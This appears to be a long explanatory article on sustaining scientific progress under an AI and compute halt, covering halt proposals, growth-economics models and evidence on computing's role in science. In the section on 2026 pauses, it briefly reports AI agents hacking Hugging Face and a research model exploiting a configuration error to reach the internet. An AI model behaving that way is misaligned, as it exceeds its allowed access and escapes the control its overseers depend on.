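# Sustaining scientific progress under a halt on computing and AI development

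## What a halt would freeze and what it would leave running

A halt on AI development is an enforced stop to building more capable artificial intelligence, with or without a limit on computing hardware. A halt with a planned end is usually called a pause. Most people who want a halt fear superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some critics object that a halt would lead to avoidable deaths and reduce economic growth, because researchers in many fields now rely on AI and on ever faster computers. Others object that nobody could enforce it. Some supporters answer that discovery could continue by other means, since people who now build AI could move into other sciences and biotechnology could make future researchers more able. Whether they are right depends first on what a halt would stop, and the proposals differ a good deal on this.

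Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. Training starts with pre-training, in which the model picks up general patterns from huge datasets. Post-training then refines the model or fits it to particular tasks. Inference means running a finished model, as when a chemist types a question and gets an answer, and it leaves the parameters unchanged. Most proposals for a halt would restrict training and leave inference largely alone.

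### Four meanings of "halt"

The mildest version of a halt is a cap on training runs, a legal limit on the compute used to make any one model. Working scientists would notice no change on the day it took effect, because existing models and supercomputers would still run and laboratories could still train small models of their own. But the next generation of general models would not arrive. An open letter in March 2023 proposed a rough, temporary version of such a cap. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months.

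A cap on hardware limits the chips that someone may own or run without supervision. Its main purpose is to make a training cap enforceable, since inspectors cannot check a training run on machines they cannot find. A limit aimed at AI clusters would not apply to laptops or office servers. A laboratory with a large cluster of AI chips would have to register it and accept monitoring, or move the chips to a supervised data centre and use them remotely.

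An October 2026 proposal would restrict the type of chip instead of the number. More than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere want manufacturers to stop making chips that can train frontier models, for perhaps ten years, and make "inference-only" chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the proposal, told Nautilus that these chips would run existing models very efficiently but be of no practical use for training new ones. A biologist could keep querying existing models, but to train her own she would presumably need an exemption or older chips still in circulation.

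Caps on training and hardware weaken with time because of algorithmic progress, as programmers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that rate held, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. This is the argument for banning certain AI research, including work on better training methods and often on better AI chips. Scientists outside AI would keep all their tools under such a ban, but machine-learning researchers would lose much of their field. The border would be hard to draw, because a better way to train a protein model may also be a better way to train a general one.

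A full computing freeze goes much further, stopping growth in the world's total computing capacity or in the performance of its chips. Scientists would keep all their existing machines, including supercomputers, and could replace worn-out ones. But a climate group that needed ten times its present computing power could get it only by taking machine time from other users. The freeze therefore affects even fields that use no AI, and it is the hardest case for the claim that science could go on as before.

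### The MIRI agreement

Scher and Abecassis belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. Their November 2025 draft combines a training cap, a hardware cap and a research ban, in enough detail to show what a laboratory would keep. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto, and a technical body under them would do the daily work.

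| Training compute | Rule | For scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report, no approval | About a week on 16 H100 chips |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, prior approval and monitoring; approved techniques only | 10^24 takes about two years on 16 H100 chips |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, in post-training | Prohibited | Covers any further training of models that predate the agreement |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exemptions | DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 |

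The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts its capacity at three to ten times that of most consumer PC hardware, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. The times in the table are the number of operations in a training run divided by the chips' speed. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit ones. If a training run uses half of the maximum 8-bit speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Someone with 16 unregistered chips could then reach the monitored band, which starts at 10^22 operations, in 7.3 days, and the prohibited band, which starts at 10^24, in two years.

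The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is below the training compute of models already in daily use. OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24, and MIRI counts about 30 above 10^25, of which GPT-4 was the earliest. Both counts must be higher by now. The agreement would prohibit anyone from repeating GPT-4's training run but would let GPT-4 stay in service. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave a margin for better methods. They leave old models alone partly because developers have released the weights of many of them to the public, which makes a recall hopeless. The AI available to scientists would therefore stay near its level on the day of signing, rather than fall to what 10^24 FLOP can produce. A university group could also adapt an existing model to its own subject using up to 10^23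 FLOP, the post-training limit, though it would need approval to use more than 10^22.

The draft sets its hardware threshold at 16 H100s or the equivalent, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Governments would have 120 days to find and register everything larger and move it into declared facilities. Private owners could keep their chips. Some smaller clusters would have to move into a bigger data centre, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud computing customers do now. Ordinary computing would continue. Members could trade non-AI processors freely with one another, and factories could keep making AI chips wherever inspectors can track the output.

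Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among their examples of clusters that need monitoring, so a machine that simulates the climate would be monitored even if nobody had ever trained an AI on it. Inspectors could be less strict with such a site than with a former AI training centre. But the technical body could also slow the links between chips, limit the chips' speed or numerical precision, and have AI hardware switched off where it cannot verify what the hardware is doing. Large simulations need fast links too, and some need high precision, so these restrictions would hurt them if applied to a shared machine.

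The research ban matters more in the long run. It covers the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and advances in the fabrication of "AI-relevant" chips. A separate clause lets the two leading powers limit yearly production of AI chips to replacement and modest growth, so for these chips the draft comes fairly close to a computing freeze. Scher and colleagues expect little collateral damage outside AI, but they note that some of the processes used to make AI chips also make smartphone chips, and many scientific supercomputers run on the same accelerators as AI. The draft does not restrict the machines people own now or processors with no use in AI, but the supercomputers of 2035 may be slower than they would otherwise have been. The notes to the draft include two harsher options, stopping all production of AI chips and destroying existing ones. Scher and colleagues rejected both because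 they judged that monitoring could work and that the chips were worth having.

The draft treats narrow scientific AI more leniently. It encourages application-specific work in drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, and the technical body may exempt activities such as medical technology even from the 10^24 ceiling. (The physicist Anthony Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for AI that stays a limited instrument of its users.) But without an exemption, a team that wanted to train a drug-discovery model on more than 10^22 FLOP would have to open its code and data to review, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for on-site American and Chinese inspectors to consent in writing, and either country could refuse.

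### Who wants a halt, and where matters stand

Scher and colleagues argue for a halt because it is difficult to give an AI dependable goals. Training sets a model's hundreds of billions of parameters automatically, and engineers can't tell from them what the finished system will pursue. Scher and colleagues think human extinction is a plausible result of building a superintelligence this way, and that even a 10% chance of it would justify stopping, for decades if need be. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Other people might support a halt to protect jobs or to keep biological weapons out of reach. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on AI governance recommends that governments first build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop,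 and then probably use it.

On this view, a halt in one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. National bills have been proposed nonetheless. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes American legislation of 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

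"Pacing" is a weaker demand than a halt and, in late 2026, a more popular one in the industry. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls for government support for an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter does not specify how much to slow development. The AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean control over when AIs above a given level of capability get built in a given jurisdiction. A halt would be the extreme case.

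In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its AI work for weeks at a time, on terms it set itself. After its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller runs and work on customer products continued. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get onto the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, until 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

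Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (the fit between an AI's behaviour and what people intend). Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* also describes a trial rule under which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. This is a fair objection about proof, but the newsletter's author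 still believes the company moved something, because the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale mentions a delay of more than a month.

None of this took away the models scientists already had, and Anthropic released new ones on 9 November. It also doesn't amount to a halt, because no outside authority can make the companies keep to it. According to Nautilus, the governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. No halt was in force at the end of November 2026.

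### What could stand in for growing compute

Under a halt, scientists would keep roughly their present tools but lose the improvements they had been counting on. The proposals for making up the difference rely on people. Countries could train and employ more researchers. They could also allocate existing researchers better, for instance by recruiting from AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top firms have around 5,000 technical staff. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, is a precedent. A third option is to make researchers more able, by treating people now alive or by selecting and editing embryos. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued against superintelligence in a 2025 book, favour human enhancement of some kind. These options differ greatly in speed. A physicist can change employers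 within months and a new doctoral student needs several years, while a child from an embryo selected today would not be publishing research until about 2050.

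## How discovery slows when computing stops growing

Growth economists' standard model of how research effort turns into progress gives a rough idea of how much a computing freeze would slow discovery. The model starts from a difference between ideas and other goods. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares a computer with the code of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. Economists call the computer rival, because one person's use of it gets in the way of another's, and the code non-rival.

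Ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the number per person, and that stock depends on how many people are looking for new ones. Paul Romer brought this reasoning into growth theory in 1990 and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2018. Computing is a rival input, but freezing it would prevent discoveries that everyone could have used.

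### The idea equation

The model comes down to one equation:

g = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas and g is its yearly growth rate. S is research input, which in the simplest version is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Doubling S doubles growth if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.68 if λ is 0.75, because some teams are chasing the same result. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, each doubling of A cuts the growth from a given research input to one eighth.

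For growth to hold steady, S^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of research input, g_S, and the second at β times g. Steady growth is therefore

g = (λ/β) · g_S

Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. It implies that a one-off increase in research speeds up discovery only temporarily. With λ at 1 and β at 3, a world that doubled its research input relative to the previous trend would end up with 26% more knowledge than otherwise, but its knowledge would again grow at the old rate. The same limit applies to every one-off substitute for compute, such as moving AI engineers into other sciences.

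An older family of models sets β to zero. In these models, a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate forever, so a freeze would hold growth at its current rate. How much a freeze would slow discovery therefore depends heavily on whether β is above zero.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by comparing progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. For most fields they divided research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For diseases they counted scientific publications. Research productivity is then progress divided by effort. The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), reports these changes:

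| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | Up 5-fold | Down 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | Up 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold |
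| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | Up 9-fold | Down 5-fold |
| Cancer survival, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | Up 14-fold | Down 5-fold |
| Heart disease deaths, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | Up 24-fold | Down 25-fold |

Chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 35% growth a year, but the industry kept up this pace only by expanding its research by about 6.8% a year. If λ is 1, the steady-growth formula gives a β of 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2, which is low. Each doubling required only about 15% more research than the one before, and research productivity fell 18-fold because there were so many doublings. Jones, who also co-wrote the study, puts β at about 3 for the whole economy.

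The size of these effects depends on how one measures them. Bloom and colleagues find that productivity in chip research fell 8-fold on their narrowest industry-wide measure and about 350-fold when they count only Intel and AMD. In their *Online Appendix*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) repeat the calculations with other wage series and get a β of 2.5 or 2.6 for the economy, 0.2 for chips and up to 6.4 for corn. One of the two cotton measures gives a negative β, which would mean that ideas there got easier to find.

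In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. For chips, Bloom and colleagues define it as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chipmakers were adding over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. Guzey and colleagues also point out that the definition changes between fields. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in crop yields in percentages, although yields rose in roughly a straight line, and progress in medicine in years of life saved. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, also asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

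I think this objection applies more to the study's title than to its use here. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate question is whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, and people who fear that a halt would reduce economic growth are also talking about percentage growth. The objection is stronger against comparisons between fields, because an 18-fold decline for chips and a 25-fold decline for heart disease don't measure the same thing. The medical results have a further weakness, since scientists may now publish more papers per unit of work.

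Old fields may also run out of ideas while new ones keep opening. Steam power gave way to electricity and then to semiconductors, so studying one technology at a time could miss where progress comes from. The figure for the whole economy avoids this problem, but it relies on total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that economists can't explain by the amount of labour and machinery. Guzey and colleagues consider TFP a terrible measure of innovation. Jones himself notes that it fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, which surely did not lose ideas in that time, so it must also reflect how well an economy uses its resources. Still, research effort in the United States rose 23-fold while TFP growth stayed flat or fell. Only a very large measurement error would make that compatible with a β of zero, though the value of 3 is much less certain.

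### Where American growth came from

If ideas keep getting harder to find, steady growth needs ever more research input. The United States had that for decades, mostly from sources that will run out. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, and Jones divides this growth roughly as follows:

| Source | Percentage points per year | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More schooling | 0.5 | People can't spend their whole lives in school |
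| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share can't pass 100% |
| Better allocation of people and capital | 0.3 | The gain ends once allocation is as good as it can be |
| More of the workforce in research | 0.7 | The share can't pass 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Lasts as long as the population grows |

Americans averaged about 4 years of schooling in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, but the most recent generations seem to have levelled off at slightly under 14. The share of the population in work rose from 55% to 62% as women took jobs. The allocation figure rests largely on one estimate of the gains from less discrimination against women and Black Americans, and Jones says it is very uncertain. The split between the last two rows is also partly an assumption. He takes λ/β to be one third and workforce growth to be 1% a year, which gives 0.3 points for population, and he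 attributes the rest of the growth in ideas to the rising share of people in research.

On these numbers, only the growth in the last row can continue indefinitely. Growth in living standards would eventually fall from 2% a year to 0.3% even without a halt on computing. That could take a long time. Fewer than 10 million people worldwide work full-time in research, or one or two in every thousand, so countries could go on increasing that share for a century. But growth in research employment in the rich countries of the OECD slowed from 4.1% a year in 1981–2003 to 2.8% in 2003–2018. With China and Russia included, growth in the later period was slightly higher, at 3.0% a year.

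Low birth rates make the outlook worse. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to stay level without immigration. According to the United Nations data that Jones uses, the rate in 2015–2020 was 1.3 in Italy and Spain, 1.4 in Japan, 1.7 in China, 1.8 in the United States and 2.2 in India. The rate for high-income countries as a group was 1.7, so their populations will shrink in the long run unless births recover or immigrants fill the gap.

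### A freeze in numbers

None of this separates computing from other research inputs. The simplest way to add it is to write research input as

S = L^(1−α) · C^α

where L is the number of researchers and C is the amount of computing they use. The exponent α says how much computing matters. If α is 0.05, doubling all the computing in science adds about 3.5% to research input, and doubling the number of researchers adds 93%. Research input then grows at (1−α)·g_L + α·g_C, where g_L and g_C are the growth rates of researchers and compute, and steady growth in knowledge is

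g = (λ/β) · [(1−α)·g_L + α·g_C]

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1, β is 3 and α is 0.05, and that the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and computing by 30%. Research input then grows by 2.45% a year, with 0.95 percentage points coming from people and 1.5 from computing. Knowledge grows at a third of that rate, or 0.82% a year, before the freeze. Once computing is fixed, only people add to the growth of research input, and the growth rate of knowledge falls towards 0.32% a year.

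It gets there slowly, because the freeze leaves scientists all the computing they already have. Each year, the growth rate shrinks by a fraction equal to β·g minus the growth of research input. In the first year this is 2.45% minus 0.95%, or 1.5%, so growth slips from 0.82% to about 0.80%. The full path is

g(t) = g* / [1 − (1 − g*/g₀) · e^(−λ·g_S·t)]

where g₀ is growth before the freeze, g* is its eventual level and g_S is now 0.95%. After thirty years growth is still about 0.59%, and half of the eventual decline takes 34 years. Jones gives a half-life of only 14 years for an economy with the same β whose growth is falling from 2% to 1%, but in his example research input keeps growing by 3% a year, which makes the adjustment quicker.

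The loss in knowledge builds up more slowly still. Ten years after the freeze, the stock of ideas is 0.5% smaller than it would have been. The gap is 3.9% after thirty years and 24% after a century. In this model, a halt of a decade or so therefore appears to do little harm, at least as far as computing capacity goes, while a permanent freeze appears to do a lot.

Computing has such a large effect here because it grows so fast. In one version of the model, Jones has researchers use ordinary capital, which grows only as fast as the economy. Long-run growth is then n/(β−α), where n is the population growth rate. With the same α and β and 1% population growth, this is 0.34%, so freezing ordinary capital would barely reduce growth. Computing's 5% share matters because 5% of its 30% growth rate is more than the whole contribution of people.

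The illustration assumes that computing would otherwise have grown by 30% a year forever, which is impossible because better chips need ever more researchers too. If chip research could expand by only 1% a year, a β of 0.2 implies that chip density would eventually grow by about 5% a year. If growth in computing slowed to the same rate, knowledge would grow by 0.40% a year without a freeze, compared with 0.32% with one. Much of the slowdown in the example would then have come anyway, and the freeze would bring it forward.

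If computing stopped growing, the formula implies that the number of researchers would have to rise by about 2.6% a year instead of 1% to keep knowledge growing at 0.82%. The number of researchers worldwide grew faster than that between 2003 and 2018, but it did so because the share of people working in research rose, and that share would have to keep rising indefinitely.

### If people cannot replace computers

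The formula for S assumes that people can always fill in for computers, if less and less easily. In the language of economics, it has an elasticity of substitution of one. This is generous. No number of extra meteorologists could do by hand what a weather model does. A more cautious version is

S = [(1−α)·L^ρ + α·C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity is 1/(1−ρ) and a negative ρ puts it below one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an elasticity of 0.61 between human researchers and computing, though only for research on AI itself.

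If the elasticity of substitution is below one and computing (C) is frozen, research input (S) cannot exceed α^(1/ρ) times C, however many people join. Growth in knowledge then falls towards zero instead of settling at the 0.32% given by the simpler formula.

The height of the ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity, though. Suppose that people and computing each count as 1 on the day of the freeze and α is again 0.05. With Tadepalli's elasticity, the ceiling is about 108 times the initial research input, and getting there would take centuries if the number of researchers grew by 1% a year. With an elasticity of 0.2, the ceiling is only about twice the initial input. Even then, growth would slow little in the first few decades. Research input would grow by 0.95% a year at the start, 0.85% after thirty years and 0.26% after a century.

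A freeze on computing may slow discovery only mildly at first. When two inputs can't replace each other well, the scarcer one limits output. Jones describes this effect in automation generally, where work that machines do well becomes a smaller part of the economy and growth comes to depend on essential tasks that are hard to improve. Computing has grown far faster than the number of scientists, so in most fields scientists are probably the scarcer input today, and a freeze would take decades to reverse that. Fields where researchers already wait for machine time would be affected much sooner. In the extreme case, where every scientist needs a fixed amount of computing and all of it is in use, adding a scientist produces no more discoveries.

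### Constant and shrinking research input

Suppose next that the number of researchers stops growing as well. Research input is then constant, and people sometimes assume that discovery would come to an end. In this model it does not. As Tadepalli shows for the same idea equation, A^β rises in line with the total research done so far. With constant input that total goes up by the same amount every year, so

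A(t) = A₀ · (1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β)

With β at 3, knowledge grows roughly as the cube root of time. It has no upper limit, but its growth rate keeps falling. The table compares this with the earlier example; both start from 0.82%.

| Years after the freeze | Growth if researchers increase 1% a year | Knowledge lost compared with no freeze | Growth if research input is constant | Knowledge lost compared with no freeze |
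| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.71% | 0.5% | 0.66% | 0.9% |
| 30 | 0.59% | 3.9% | 0.47% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 0.41% | 24% | 0.24% | 33% |

For the first few decades, knowledge under constant research input stays close to the path it would follow if it grew at 0.82% a year, because scientists are still working at the full strength they had on the day of the freeze. Over the very long run, progress slows drastically. At 0.82% a year, knowledge doubles every 85 years. With constant research input, the first doubling takes about 290 years and the second takes almost 2,300 more.

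If research input shrinks, knowledge does have a ceiling. Jones works out the case in which the number of researchers falls at a steady rate η:

A* = A₀ · (1 + β·g₀/(λ·η))^(1/β)

If research input fell by 0.5% a year, again starting from growth of 0.82%, knowledge could never rise more than 81% above its present level. Jones calls this outcome the "empty planet", where living standards stagnate while the population disappears. He finds a ceiling even when β is zero.

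Falling birth rates are a serious argument against a permanent freeze. If the number of scientists fell by 0.5% a year while computing grew by 30% a year, research input would still rise by about 1% a year, and knowledge could grow by 0.34% a year. If computing were frozen, knowledge would instead approach a ceiling. Supporters of a halt can answer that 30% growth would not have lasted anyway, and that a few decades of frozen computing would not determine whether the population recovers.

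### How well the key numbers are known

In the main example, the share of growth that a freeze eventually removes depends mostly on α. Growth falls by 23% if α is 0.01 (from 0.43% to 0.33%), by 61% if α is 0.05, and by 77% if α is 0.10 (from 1.30% to 0.30%). The share also depends on how fast the number of researchers is assumed to grow. If α is 0.05 and that rate is 3% a year instead of 1%, growth falls by about a third, from 1.45% to 0.95%.

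The ratio λ/β scales growth before and after the freeze equally, so it affects the loss in percentage points but not the proportion of growth lost. There is no agreed value for λ. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1, partly because dividing spending by wages already gives less weight to less talented researchers, and note that others have considered values above 1. Tadepalli says that, in his model of AI research, the data cannot separate λ from the other exponents. Jones's value of one third for λ/β is also an assumption. He cites studies of immigration to the United States and of the resettlement of East Germans after the Second World War that put the corresponding figure between 0.7 and 1.3, though he suspects that some of the measured gain is activity that moved from one region to another. At 0.9, growth in the example would fall from 2.2% to about 0.9%. Jones finds it remarkable how little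 work has been done to measure this number.

There is even less evidence on α for science as a whole, and the usual statistics obscure its value. Suppose a laboratory spends the same share of its budget on computers every year and gets 30% more computing for the money each year. Its research effort, measured as spending divided by wages, does not change, so the benefit of the better machines is counted as higher research productivity. In that case, Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β are too low, because real research input grew faster than they measured. Jones observes that microscopes, computers, DNA sequencing machines and the internet have been automating parts of research for a century without any rise in American growth. Such tools may add little, or they may have added a great deal and kept growth from falling long ago.

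## What faster computers have contributed to science

What computers add is easier to see in single applications than in economy-wide statistics, because researchers can count the calculations and score the results. Thompson, Ge and Manso did this for chess, the board game Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They measured computing power directly, whereas most earlier economists had measured spending on information technology.

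### Five fields

For each field, the researchers fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope gives the improvement that came with each tenfold increase in computing. They also calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for.

| Field | Data | Gain per tenfold increase in computing | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
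| Chess | Programs from 1957 to 2019 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | Programs since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather | US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.30 to 0.36°F | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | Five programs | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration | BP's exploratory offshore wells | Success rate up 43 percentage points | 85% |

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 242 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 80% in a match. The protein score measures how closely a predicted molecular shape matches the shape found in the laboratory.

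The main finding is that steady gains took exponential growth in computing. In chess, each tenfold increase in computing power added 242 Elo points. Computing power grew by 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, and this accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained each year. Weather forecasting gives a similar result. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American weather agency, increased its computing power by roughly half every year from 1972 to 2017, or about eight tenfold increases in total. That was enough for a 2.7°F improvement in three-day forecasts. The actual error fell by 2.8°F, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F.

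A computing freeze would affect these systems sooner than it would affect discovery in the growth model, which slows over decades. A forecast's accuracy depends on the size of the computer that produces it, so the improvement from bigger computers would stop at once. For example, if the relation holds and NOAA's computing would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace, a ten-year freeze would leave three-day forecasts about 0.6°F less accurate than they could have been.

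Thompson and colleagues also estimate the percentage change in performance for each 1% increase in computing. It ranges from 0.02% for seven-day weather forecasts to 0.11% for oil. By comparison, a 1% increase in ordinary capital raises national output by 0.25% to 0.4%. The computing estimates are close to the values of α tried in the growth model, but they don't measure α, because each describes the performance of one system rather than the research input of a whole science.

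There is much less evidence for protein folding and oil than for chess and weather. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from the main protein-folding competition and could work out the computing power for only five programs. For oil, they planned to study four companies but kept only BP, because two had too little data and Chevron's looked unreliable. The BP estimate also relies on a correction of 14 percentage points a year for wells getting harder to find. BP's computing power rose 200,000-fold in about two decades. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that would have raised its success rate by more than 200 percentage points, so the estimate makes sense only if the correction is about as large as they assume.

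### Correlation and cause

Two quantities that both rise for sixty years will correlate closely whether or not one causes the other. Chess ratings rose as computing power grew, but chess programmers also became more skilled and their methods improved. A regression that includes only computing will overstate its effect by counting much of what the programmers contributed. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use more computing power.

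Their main defence is that engineers in these fields test the effect directly. Before NOAA buys a machine twice as fast, it can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours on the old one and see whether the forecast improves. When planning its hardware, the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, made its own estimate of 200 Elo points per tenfold increase. Thompson adds in MIT News' *Q&A* that NOAA's forecasts improve sharply when a bigger computer arrives. Weather services and oil companies have also spent heavily on computing, which suggests that it helps. This argument from spending is weaker for chess after 1997, when the cost of the hardware in use fell.

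A stricter test in the study's appendix compares changes in computing with changes in performance, rather than their levels. Two unrelated trends would usually fail it. The Go result passes easily, at 209 points per tenfold increase in computing. The oil estimate falls by half, to 22 percentage points. Three-day weather forecasts still improve, by 0.21°F, but the effect at four to seven days is too small to distinguish from chance. In chess, the slope drops from 242 points to 93 and is only weakly significant. At 93 points, computing would account for 13 of the 37.6 Elo points gained each year, instead of 34. The test may be too strict, since programmers need time to learn to use a new machine.

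The appendix also has results from Rosetta@home, a project that predicts protein shapes on volunteers' computers. Its researchers applied more computing to the same method. In the regression table, the gain from a tenfold increase in computing is 0.003 to 0.008, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be less than one point in a hundred. The accompanying text gives 3% to 8%, which doesn't match. If the table is right, most of the 6.7 points in the main study came from new methods, though these may have needed large computers to work at all.

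Computing clearly improved results in these fields, but it is uncertain how much of the progress came from computing alone. For chess, the two estimates of its share range from a third to nine tenths.

### Better methods on old machines

Chess also shows how far better methods can replace hardware. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) took Stockfish 8, a modern program rated about 3,400, and cut its computing to the level of an ordinary 1997 desktop computer. It still played at about 3,000, well above Kasparov. He estimates that it would have matched Kasparov on a 486 processor from 1994, without any of Deep Blue's 480 special chips. Better programming was therefore worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing. Faster hardware can also make up for weaker programming, since old chess programs play much better on new machines.

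The rate of algorithmic improvement varies widely across other problems. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, traced 113 families of algorithms, each made up of methods for solving the same problem exactly. Nearly half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. In sorting, for example, a simple method called bubble sort may need 500 billion comparisons to put a million records in order, while merge sort needs about 20 million. No single chip upgrade provides a comparable 25,000-fold gain.

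The gains also grow with the size of the problem. For inputs of a thousand items, 18% of algorithm families improved faster than hardware, and the median family improved by 6% a year. Those figures rose to 30% and 15% for a million items, and to 43% and 28% for a billion. Better algorithms would therefore help most during a freeze in fields with very large datasets, such as genetics. They are a less dependable source of progress than chips were, because the improvements come in rare, large jumps. These jumps have also become less frequent since the 1970s, perhaps because some algorithms have reached their mathematical limit. Sherry and Thompson leave out approximate methods, which may have improved more.

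*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) looked at a smaller set of problems and found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. If hardware stopped improving and algorithms kept their pace, progress measured in tenfold steps would continue at a third to a half of its former rate.

Algorithms might not keep improving at the same pace, however. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that programmers always have plenty of ideas for better methods but can't explore most of them until hardware is fast enough. If so, a hardware freeze would gradually slow progress in algorithms too. The chess result doesn't rule this out, because although Stockfish can run on a machine from 1994, its programmers developed it on much faster ones.

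### Weather forecasts on a fraction of the computing

Weather forecasting is now the clearest case in science of a method replacing hardware. A conventional model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of motion and heat for each box, step by step. Halving the width, length and height of the boxes takes about eight times the computing. Forecasters also run the model dozens of times from slightly different starting points to see how much the results vary. A machine-learned model instead learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Training it takes effort, but the trained model needs little computing to produce a forecast.

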